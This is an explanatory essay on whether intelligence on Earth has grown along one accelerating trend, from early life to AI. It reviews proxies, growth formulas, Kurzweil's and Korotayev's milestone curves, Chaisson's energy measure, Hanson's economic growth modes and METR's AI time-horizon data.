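# Has intelligence grown along one long-run trend, and does the move from brains to computers drive it?

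## What a trend in intelligence would be, and how to read its curves

The history of intelligence on Earth spans some four billion years, from single cells that sense and respond to chemicals, through animals with nervous systems and then humans, to machines that write software. Several writers hold that this whole history follows one accelerating curve. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, back to older machines and forward to intelligent robots. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea further, to all of evolution. Other scholars see separate stages, a slowdown, or no general trend.

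The claim raises two questions: whether intelligence has grown along a single regular trend, and whether a change of substrate explains the speed of that growth. A substrate is the physical material that stores and processes information, such as DNA, nerve tissue or silicon. Either part of the claim could be true without the other. Intelligence could have risen smoothly for reasons unrelated to substrate, such as growing populations exchanging more ideas. Or electronics could have abruptly sped up its growth after billions of years without any regular trend.

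### What goes on the vertical axis

A curve needs a quantity, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviewed six definitions, from IQ scores to the power to predict, and found none that researchers widely accept. A usable one comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Nothing in it depends on neurons or silicon, so it can cover a worm, a person or a program. Legg and Hutter also gave it a mathematical form:

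Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry the most weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Nobody can run that test, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure computes K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for grading real agents directly.

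Animals are hard to rank by intelligence, even without including machines. IQ doesn't work because it measures a person relative to other people. Survival and number of offspring don't work either, because by that standard, as Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, reject the idea of a single ladder with primates at the top. For example, *Heliconius* butterflies have greatly enlarged brain centres for learning and better long-term visual memory than their relatives, but are no better at learning smells. Fish have brains about ten times smaller, relative to body size, than those of birds and mammals, but can do some similar mental tasks.

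Authors who draw long curves therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for intelligence. The main ones are:

- genome size, the amount of DNA (or of functional DNA) that an organism carries;
- brain size, often corrected for body size, a ratio that biologists call encephalization;
- the number of neurons in a brain;
- the time between major events in the history of life and technology;
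- human population or economic output;
- computing speed, often per dollar;
- performance on tasks, such as test scores or the length of job a machine can finish.

The time between major events is the only proxy that covers the whole period, but it measures how quickly changes followed one another, not what any organism or machine can do. Each of the other proxies covers only part of the period, since bacteria have no brains and computers have no genomes. Using them to draw a curve from the first cells to present machines means joining several of them end to end, and whoever draws the curve chooses where to join them.

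Even a careful proxy for a short period can mislead about the size of a step. One such proxy is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs with automatic scoring, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates on METR's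 scale are 33 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI.

### Whose intelligence

A claim about a trend must also specify whether it concerns the most intelligent individual alive, the average organism, or the total information processing on Earth, because these can move in different directions. For example, with neuron count as the proxy, a sea might hold 1,000 worms with 300 neurons each. The maximum and the average are both 300, and the total is 300,000. Some time later, the sea could hold one animal with 10,000 neurons, 400 of the worms, and 9,599 sponges, which have no neurons. The maximum has then risen more than thirtyfold, while the average has dropped to 13 and the total has fallen by more than half, to 130,000.

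In real cases too, the maximum, average and total can change separately. The first brains raised the maximum but did not change the average organism, which was still a microbe. Human population growth from one billion to eight billion multiplied the total amount of human thought without requiring anyone to be cleverer. Most of the famous long curves track the maximum, though curves built on population or world output track something closer to a total.

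### Three kinds of growth

Three formulas recur in the debate. Ord (2026) derives each from a rule about how fast a quantity A changes, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help build their successors. In the table, A₀ is the starting value of A, k sets the pace of change and K is an upper limit.

| Growth | Rule for the rate of change | Value at time t |
|---|---|---|
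| Exponential | kA | A₀ · e^(kt) |
| Hyperbolic (simplest case) | kA² | A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) |
| Logistic | kA · (1 − A/K) | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) · e^(−kt)) |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, here t = 1/(kA₀). Logistic growth starts out exponential, slows as A nears the ceiling and traces an S, with its bend at half the ceiling. With a starting value of 1, an initial pace of about 1% a year and a logistic ceiling of 100, the values are:

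| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 7.39 | none (infinite at year 100) | 6.95 |
| 460 | 99.5 | none | 50.1 |
| 700 | 1,097 | none | 91.7 |

The formula reaches infinity at the critical date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do so. A hyperbola can describe a process well for a while, but it must stop fitting before that date. The "technological singularity" is a different idea, a supposed period in which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or follow, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Some curves also grow faster than an exponential without reaching infinity. If the rate of change is A · log A, for example, the doubling time keeps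 shrinking forever, but A is finite at every date.

### The same curves on different axes

On linear axes, exponential growth looks like a curve that steepens throughout, hyperbolic growth stays low for a long time and then rises almost vertically, and logistic growth forms an S. The type of growth is hard to judge by eye because any fast growth looks flat early on and dramatic at the end, wherever the plot ends.

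A semi-logarithmic chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, a hyperbola bends upward, and a logistic curve starts straight and then levels off. An error that multiplies every value by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. For example, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

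Double-logarithmic charts have logarithmic scales on both axes, and those for the history of life usually count time backwards from a chosen date. They suit very long records and are the normal form for the milestone curve, which plots the gaps between major events against how long ago they happened. A hyperbola gives a straight line if time is counted back from the date at which its formula becomes infinite. An exponential gives a curve that is almost flat near the end date and falls more and more steeply further back. A logistic curve has much the same shape, so the two are hard to tell apart on this kind of chart, though a semi-logarithmic chart shows the difference clearly.

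The shape of the curve also depends on the end date. The hyperbola in the table rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, between ten years and one year before year 100. If the years are counted back from year 90 instead, it rises only from 5 to 9.1 over the same interval, and the straight line bends downward. A reader who sees a straight line should check both axes and the end date before calling the growth exponential.

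### Why the early part of a curve settles little

In year 10 the three columns of the table differ by less than 1%, and few proxies for intelligence are anywhere near that accurate. The hyperbola diverges first, but a different exponential, one that doubles every 50 years, stays within about 6% of it for the first 50 years. The two become easy to tell apart only later, when the hyperbola doubles again in 25 years and then in 12.5, while the exponential still takes 50.

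The logistic curve is harder to distinguish from an exponential. Its first four doublings take 70, 71, 74 and 78 years, while every doubling of the exponential takes 69. The difference becomes clear only in the fifth and sixth doublings, which take 90 and 133 years. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes the value in year 100 from 2.67 to 2.71, so the early values give almost no information about the ceiling.

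There is a current dispute of this kind over METR's chart. METR (2026) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements and estimated that it had already bent, on 6 June 2025. Part of the disagreement comes from the scale used for fitting. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the few largest and latest values dominate their fit, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early and late doublings equal weight. METR objects that when only the left side of a logistic curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

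Later measurements went against the early bend. A logistic curve bends at half its ceiling. METR puts the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a bend two months earlier implies a ceiling of roughly four and a half hours. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update with longer tasks showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, with weaker results on work that called for judgment.

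Ge and colleagues offered their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. Their more durable result is a proof that the product of several logistic curves with staggered bends keeps climbing until the last bend has passed. A trend that looks like an unbroken exponential can therefore consist of successive technologies that each level off. In that case, whether the trend continues depends on whether another technology arrives, which cannot be predicted from the curve.

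### Material, arrangement and method of improvement

A system can improve while its material stays the same, so the question about substrate needs two more terms. One is architecture, the way a system's parts work together. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, define it for nervous systems as the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow available for building computations. They distinguish five architectures, all in nerve tissue. A hydra has a diffuse net with no centre. In a flatworm, signals run mainly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body. Insect brains add loops that feed results back to earlier stages, which allows new kinds of working memory. Vertebrates run many such loops in parallel, and humans can also alter their own control flow as they think.

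The improving process is whatever makes the system better over time. Barron and colleagues describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scheme for sorting creatures by this process. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only by natural selection. "Skinnerian" ones also learn from reward and punishment, "Popperian" ones first try out actions in an internal model, and "Gregorian" ones draw on language and on other people. Computers add deliberate design, in which engineers change the system and can copy the result.

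Architecture and the improving process can both change while the substrate stays the same, as they did many times in animals. The move from brains to computers changed all three together, so a faster pace afterwards does not by itself show that the change of substrate caused it.

The timeline below marks which of them changed. The dates down to *Homo habilis*, and the AlexNet date, come from *Intelligence Primer* (2025). The primer dates the first brain earlier than the first nervous system, so the timeline gives a range there instead. Ge and colleagues list the release dates of the language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. If the timeline were drawn to scale on a line one metre long, everything from *Homo habilis* onward would fit into the last 0.6 millimetres.

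| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 4.2 billion years ago | Last common ancestor of all living things; the first cells are older | Genes store information and natural selection improves it |
| About 1.9 billion years ago | Cells with internal compartments | Architecture of the cell |
| About 650 to 540 million years ago | First neurons, nervous systems and brains | Substrate: nerve tissue; learning gains in importance |
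| About 2.4 million years ago | *Homo habilis* | Larger brains, shared use of tools |
| About 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* | In time, language and culture as improving processes |
| About 5,000 years ago | Writing | Storage of information outside the brain |
| 1940s | First electronic computers | Substrate: electronics; deliberate design |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest | Learning from large data sets, on computers |
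| 2019 to 2023 | The language models GPT-2 and GPT-4 | Larger models and more training data |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Training in step-by-step reasoning |
| May 2026 | METR adds Claude Mythos Preview to its chart | Horizons near the limit of METR's tasks |

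## The view that one accelerating process runs from early life to machines

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) treats the sequence from genes to computers as one process, governed by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution speeds up by its nature and that technology continues biological evolution.

He sees evolution as the creation of patterns of increasing order. Each stage produces a more capable way of handling information, and the next stage starts out with that method already in hand, so it moves faster. For example, natural selection acting on DNA took billions of years to produce brains. A brain can imagine the result of an action before trying it, which is far quicker than waiting for selection to weed out the failures. People with such brains then built machines that store and process information themselves. Kurzweil divides this history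 into six epochs:

| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | Complex carbon molecules, then DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neural activity | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human knowledge combined with machines | Intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
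| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

The last two epochs are forecasts. The first four differ in where the information is, so the law is also a claim about substrate. To show how much the substrate matters, Kurzweil compares the growth of brains and computers. The most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computer capacity was roughly doubling every year. He grants that neither brain size nor computer capacity determines intelligence on its own. Electronic signals also travel about three million times faster than signals in nerves, and machines can pass on a skill by copying it.

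In a second feedback, people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with over a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. Kurzweil therefore expects "double" exponential growth in information technology, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts, or changes in basic technical approach, was doubling every ten years. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the year 2000's rate.

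### The "Countdown to Singularity" graph

Kurzweil graphs computing separately, but his evidence for the whole span is a milestone curve called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic in the main version.

The origin of life, for instance, is near four billion years on the horizontal axis and two billion on the vertical one, because complex cells, the next event, appeared about two billion years later. The personal computer, which came only 14 years before the World Wide Web, is near the other end. The points between them lie close to a straight line. Along it, the time from each event to the next is roughly half the time from that event to the present. An event 200 million years ago was followed by the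 next one about 100 million years later, and an event 200 years ago was followed by the next one about 100 years later.

Kurzweil picked these events himself, so a sceptic could suspect him of choosing ones that fit. He answered with a second graph that combines fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in their dates and in which events they include, so the points form a band instead of a line, but the slope stays the same.

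The physicist Theodore Modis had collected most of these lists for a paper published in 2002. Besides reference works, he used a university website, a biochemist's timeline of life and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him privately. He then merged similar or related events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. Kurzweil's third graph plots these milestones, except for the Big Bang.

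Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reprints the resulting 27 milestones with their dates. Some milestones group a broad range of events. One, dated to 54.6 million years ago, covers the first primates and the asteroid collision that killed the dinosaurs. Another covers the first trees, insects and reptiles as well as the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared. Critics dispute whether such lists measure anything in nature. The defenders' best answer is that a second person, working independently, got nearly the same curve.

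### Panov's independent list

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented his own list in November 2003 without knowing of Modis's work. Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. According to Korotayev, the first published version drew on 30 works, 18 of them by Russian scientists writing in Russian, and Modis had used none of the 30.

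The two lists differ a good deal. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, few of which match. Panov dates the end of the dinosaurs to 66 million years ago and dates the first stone tools 400,000 years later than Modis does.

Panov found that each phase on his list was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Durations that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many. If one phase lasts 1,000 years, the next lasts 375, the one after that 140, and all of them together last about 1,600. Panov calculated that his series would reach its limit in 2004.

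### Korotayev's formula

Korotayev studies "big history", which covers the past from the Big Bang to the present. He doubted both lists at first and still has many complaints about their dates and choice of events. He began to take them seriously when he fitted the same formula to each.

Korotayev first turned the gaps between major shifts into rates, as Panov had done, by dividing one by each gap in years. For example, Modis puts the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 1/125, or 0.008 major shifts per year. Korotayev assigns this rate to the start of the gap, 1775.

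Next he fitted a power law to the rates:

rate = C / (t* − t)^β

Here t is the calendar year, t* is the year in which the formula becomes infinite, and C and β are constants. The best fit to Modis's milestones had C = 2.054, t* = 2029 and β = 1.003. Because β is so close to 1, Korotayev dropped it:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

In 1829, for example, 200 years before 2029, the formula gives 2.054/200, or about 0.01 major shifts per year, which is one per century. In the year 29, 2,000 years before 2029, it gives one per millennium, and two million years ago it gives about one per million years. The table compares the formula with some of Modis's gaps.

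| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next milestone (years) | Gap according to the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
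| Structure of DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The fit has an R² of 0.999, meaning that the formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data. For Panov's list, Korotayev found C = 1.886, t* = 2027 and β = 1.01, with an R² of 0.9991. The two lists have different sources and mostly different events, yet they gave almost the same formula, with end dates only two years apart. Korotayev concluded that a simple regularity has governed the growth of complexity on Earth for about four billion years.

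An R² near 1 is easier to reach here than it looks, because it is calculated on the logarithms of the rates, and the rates span eight powers of ten. Over so large a range, ordinary errors barely lower it. The formula is typically off by about 20%, and by more for mammals and stone tools.

The end date also depends on only the last few milestones. Moving it from 2029 to 2049 changes the formula's rate at the start of agriculture by 0.2%, and the rates for older milestones by even less. From the same list of milestones, Panov's own method gave 2004 and Korotayev's gave 2027, so the choice of method alone can shift the date by more than two decades.

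Taken literally, the formula implies two major shifts a year by 2028. Korotayev doesn't expect that, and interprets the end date as a sign that the acceleration is giving way to a slowdown.

### Why the curve is hyperbolic

The pattern Kurzweil calls exponential does not have a constant doubling time, so no single exponential can fit both its earliest and its most recent parts. In Korotayev's formula, the rate doubles each time the number of years left until 2029 halves. It doubled between 1629 and 1829, again by 1929 and again by 1979, so the doublings took 200, 100 and 50 years. Near the beginning of life, a doubling took about two billion years.

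The growth is hyperbolic, so when the rate of major shifts doubles, it starts to rise four times as fast. The straight line in Kurzweil's graph also suggests hyperbolic growth, because both axes are logarithmic. Korotayev notes with some surprise that Kurzweil used a graph of y = 1/x, the simplest hyperbola, to explain a mathematical singularity. That graph appears a few pages after the milestone curves, which have the same form.

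Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity doesn't depend on the formula's end date, because he expects growth rates to stay finite but become so extreme that growth looks vertical to an unenhanced human. The milestones still don't support his claim that the growth is exponential.

Korotayev's formula also describes how fast milestones occur, not the level of complexity reached. If each milestone adds one unit of complexity, the total rises by the same amount whenever the time left before the end date shrinks tenfold. It therefore rises as much between 200 and 20 years before that date as between 2 billion and 200 million years before it. Treating the steep graph as a picture of intelligence itself requires a further assumption about how much each milestone added.

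Korotayev attributes the human part of the curve to a feedback between population and invention. More people produce more inventions, and inventions allow the population to grow, which shortens the wait for the next invention. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found in 1960 that world population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would become infinite in late 2026. Alexey Fomin calculated that population multiplied by about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, which fits this account because the gaps shrank by a similar factor. However, population left the hyperbola in the early 1970s, and the feedback cannot explain why the gaps were already shrinking before there were people.

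The proposed acceleration also does not require a move from brains to computers. In Modis's list, the rate of major shifts rose more than 50,000-fold between the split of humans from chimpanzees and 1900, when all advanced thinking still took place in brains. If the trend is real, most of the acceleration since that split came before the electronic computer.

### Energy flow as a common measure

A list of milestones depends on someone's judgment of which events are major. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson instead looked for a physical quantity that applies to every kind of system. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he proposes energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by its mass. He prefers it to information because biologists cannot agree on a measure of complexity based on genes. By genome size, for example, a lungfish ranks far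 above a human.

The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so it produces 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A 65-kilogram adult runs on about 130 watts of food energy, which is 2 watts per kilogram, or 10,000 times as much as the Sun. The brain weighs 1.35 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, or about 15 watts per kilogram.

The values below, converted to watts per kilogram, come mainly from Chaisson's longer survey, *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014). Those for human societies are from its sequel, *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014).

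| System | First appeared | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 5 billion years ago | 0.0002 |
| Fish and amphibians | 500 to 370 million years ago | 0.4 |
| Reptiles | 320 million years ago | 0.3 |
| Mammals | 200 million years ago | 4 |
| Birds | 125 million years ago | 9 |
| The most efficient plants | 30 million years ago | 1 |
| Human brain | 300,000 years ago | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherer society | 300,000 years ago | 4 |
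| Farming society | 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| World society today | | 50 |
| Jet airliner | 1959 | 2,300 |

Chaisson plots such values over 14 billion years and finds a roughly exponential rise, slow for stars and galaxies, faster for life and fastest for culture. He explains the rise by a broad form of selection. Systems that draw too little energy cannot sustain themselves, those that draw too much break down, and those that can handle a larger flow can support more structure and more functions. Culture changes faster than biology because people can pass on what they have learned without any change in their genes. He suspects that the overall curve is the sum of countless S-curves, each of which levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that staggered logistic curves can together keep climbing, which is much the same pattern.

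The figures support a broad trend better than a smooth one. Reptiles have a slightly lower energy rate density than the fish that preceded them, and the survey finds no strong link between energy rate density and evolution within individual animal lineages. The figure for society counts the energy that runs through engines, factories and heating systems but divides it by the mass of the people alone, so part of the jump from bodies to societies comes from leaving out the mass of the machines.

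### The objection that energy is not intelligence

An obvious objection to using this curve for intelligence is that energy rate density measures energy use. A jet airliner scores more than a hundred times as high as a human brain. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the human heart and digestive tract score about as high as the brain, and an infant's brain scores several times higher than an adult's. The measure also barely distinguishes one animal's brain from another's. Brains from insects to whales differ about a millionfold in mass, but nearly all use power at a rate within a factor of a few of 10 watts per kilogram.

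Computers are a clearer test because their performance is easy to compare. Chaisson calculates 6 watts per kilogram for ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s and 28 for a MacBook laptop. An iPhone 4 comes to about 30, though by his account it was about 100 times faster than the Cray and 20,000 times cheaper. The measure therefore stayed almost flat in the decades between the Cray and the iPhone, while computing power rose enormously.

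In reply, Chaisson accepts the distinction. He writes that energy rate density is a proposed measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence", and he does not claim that machines with high values are smarter than people. He argues that a jet scores high because flying in three dimensions under computer control is difficult, and that birds and flying insects score high among animals for the same reason, the difficulty of flight. He also sees no reason to treat the arrival of smart machines as unique, since the origin of life and the first language were turning points of the same kind.

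The reply preserves the measure but removes most of its value as evidence about intelligence. A rising energy supply could still have made greater intelligence possible, even if it does not measure intelligence. The survey cites the "expensive-brain" hypothesis that larger brains evolve only when an animal takes in more energy or uses less on other organs.

### Restatements for present-day AI

Later work has extended the idea of continuity to current AI. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* follows Chaisson in giving energy the central role. It argues that complexity has risen in living nature, technology and networks of human knowledge, and that differences in available energy point to one law behind all three, rooted in thermodynamics. Its examples include multicellular life, communication networks and growing co-authorship networks in science. However,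 these are different kinds of complexity, and each could be expected to rise even if they had separate causes.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) compares the methods of machine learning with those of the Modern Synthesis, the dominant theory of evolution in the twentieth century, and argues that later work on how organisms develop offers a better model for designing AI. He criticises neural networks mainly because training on a new task tends to destroy what a network learned before, and because engineers cannot break a network into components that they understand and can modify. A language model can adapt to new material within a conversation, but this makes no lasting change to its parameters.

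Erden believes that lessons from evolution could remove these limits and turn an AI-driven singularity from speculation into a "grounded prospect". His version of continuity is more conditional than Kurzweil's because further acceleration depends on a change in how machines learn, even if hardware keeps improving.

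## The view that growth came in separate stages, each faster than the last

Growth on Korotayev's hyperbola accelerates continuously, so the curve has no natural divisions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) instead divides the human part of the record into a few very long periods, which he calls growth modes. In his account, the doubling time stayed constant within each mode and became much shorter in the transitions between them.

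Hanson measures world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. As a proxy for intelligence, it tracks a total.

### Two million years of world product

Nobody kept accounts of world product before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it back to one million BC by combining population estimates with a rule that linked income per person to the speed of population growth. Hanson used De Long's series but dropped its three oldest population figures, which came from a single 1960 article. He replaced them with estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago, based on genetic evidence, and half a million people around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points.

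Both replacements are doubtful. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the genetic evidence concerns only the breeding population from which people today descend, not everyone alive at the time. He also checked the source of the half-million figure and found that it multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million rather than half a million. If that density were right, more people would have lived 750,000 years ago than the four million Roodman assumes for 10,000 BC, and the hunting era would show no steady growth.

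A weakness of De Long's rule for incomes is that he took it from the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War and applied it to the Stone Age. According to Roodman, he also added a quadrupling of world product between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. This gives the industrial era two extra doublings and earlier eras none, although goods improved then too.

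### Adding the modes together

Hanson first tried a plain sum of exponentials, one for each growth mode. Every mode is present from the beginning, with its own starting size and doubling time. The slowest mode is the largest at first and sets the overall growth rate. A faster one starts out too small to notice but eventually overtakes it. With four modes, the sum matched the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. However, the sum can fit data more easily because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only two or three.

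One of the four terms was awkward. It has a doubling time of 58 years, leads only from 1730 to 1903 and matches no obvious kind of economy. Hanson suspected that it was there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a formula that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the size of the old economy, y is the size of the new one, and a determines how abruptly the new one takes over. If a = 1, the formula gives x + y.

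The growth rate of the whole is a weighted average of the two economies' growth rates. The new economy's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a), where x is the size of the old economy and y the size of the new one. If the new economy is a thousandth the size of the old one, its weight in a plain sum (a = 1) is 0.1%. With a = 0.094, the value Hanson found for industry, its weight is already 34%, so the transition spreads over centuries. With a = 2.4, his value for farming, the weight is practically zero until the two economies are close in size, so the transition is abrupt. Hanson finds this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

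He prefers the CES version, which needs only three terms, has the same number of adjustable numbers and has an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time (plain sum) | Leads from | Doubling time (CES) | Leads from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
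| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions differ on the current mode. In the CES version, industry catches up with the old economy only in 2020, so the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century is part of an unfinished transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

Hanson argues that many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down when they become large relative to it. He attributes the jumps in growth to very rare exceptions, which change the economy so deeply that all of it begins to grow at their pace. He tentatively suggests that science was the exception behind the jump to industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. A new stage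 may also require an economy of a certain size, density or technical level, which would explain why it did not start earlier.

### Brains as the mode before hunting

Hanson treats the growth of the largest animal brains as the stage before hunting. A human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, so he treats brain growth as the process that set the pace until then. He concedes that brain size does not translate directly into world product.

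His 34 million years do not come from a list of the largest brains in each period. Hanson combined two trends reported by the palaeontologist Dale Russell in 1983. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million years. Multiplying the two gives brain size, so the rates add:

1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

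Over 550 million years, that makes 16 doublings. But the heaviest animals did not necessarily have the largest brains for their size, so the calculation may describe a brain that no animal ever had. A series of actual brain sizes might give a different doubling time, and so a different figure for the speed-up from the brain stage to the hunting stage.

### The forecast of a next mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that the transition to it will resemble earlier ones. He divides the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each past speed-up in turn. The table uses his CES version, with the speed-ups and growth factors rounded.

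| Transition | Growth during the earlier mode | Speed-up | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 65,000-fold (brain size) | 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 480-fold | 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 190-fold | 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

The three results are close together, but they rest on only three transitions. The first is from the growth of brains to the growth of an economy. The other two are within the economic record, and Hanson estimated that one of them was still under way.

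The date of the next growth mode is less certain than its speed. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of the economy as farming did, the next mode takes over in 2067. If it lasts for as many as hunting did, the date is 2075, and if it lasts for as many as brain growth did, the date is 2120. Hanson also tried assuming that the economy grows by a similar factor in every mode, which would put the transition in the past, in 1976 or 1996.

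The choice of formula matters even more. With the plain sum, the next doubling time could be from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the idea, gave a range of one month to four years. The figures in weeks come from a revision of May 2000. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives "days, not years", with the caveat that the record only "weakly" suggests this.

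Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the takeover by industry in 2060, but its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was nearly right.

He says that computers replacing most human labour might cause the next growth mode. The earlier economic transitions are no precedent for a move from brains to computers, since hunters, farmers and industrial workers all relied on human brains.

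### One hyperbola through the same record

Hanson's modes resemble a hyperbola over the long run. In his figures, product grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode, and growth then became about 250 times faster. Product grew 190-fold during the farming mode, and growth then became about 140 times faster. Both times, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to the size of the economy. A hyperbola has the same pattern without the steps, so the two views differ mainly on whether growth sped up gradually or suddenly.

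The population hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in 1960 follows from one equation. In Roodman's notation, the rate of change of a quantity y is:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The growth rate, dy/dt divided by y, is therefore s · y^B. If B = 0, it is constant and growth is exponential. If B = 1, it is proportional to size, which gives the simplest hyperbola. Any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date:

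y = (s · B · (t* − t))^(−1/B)

Here t* is that date, which for world population came out as Friday 13 November 2026.

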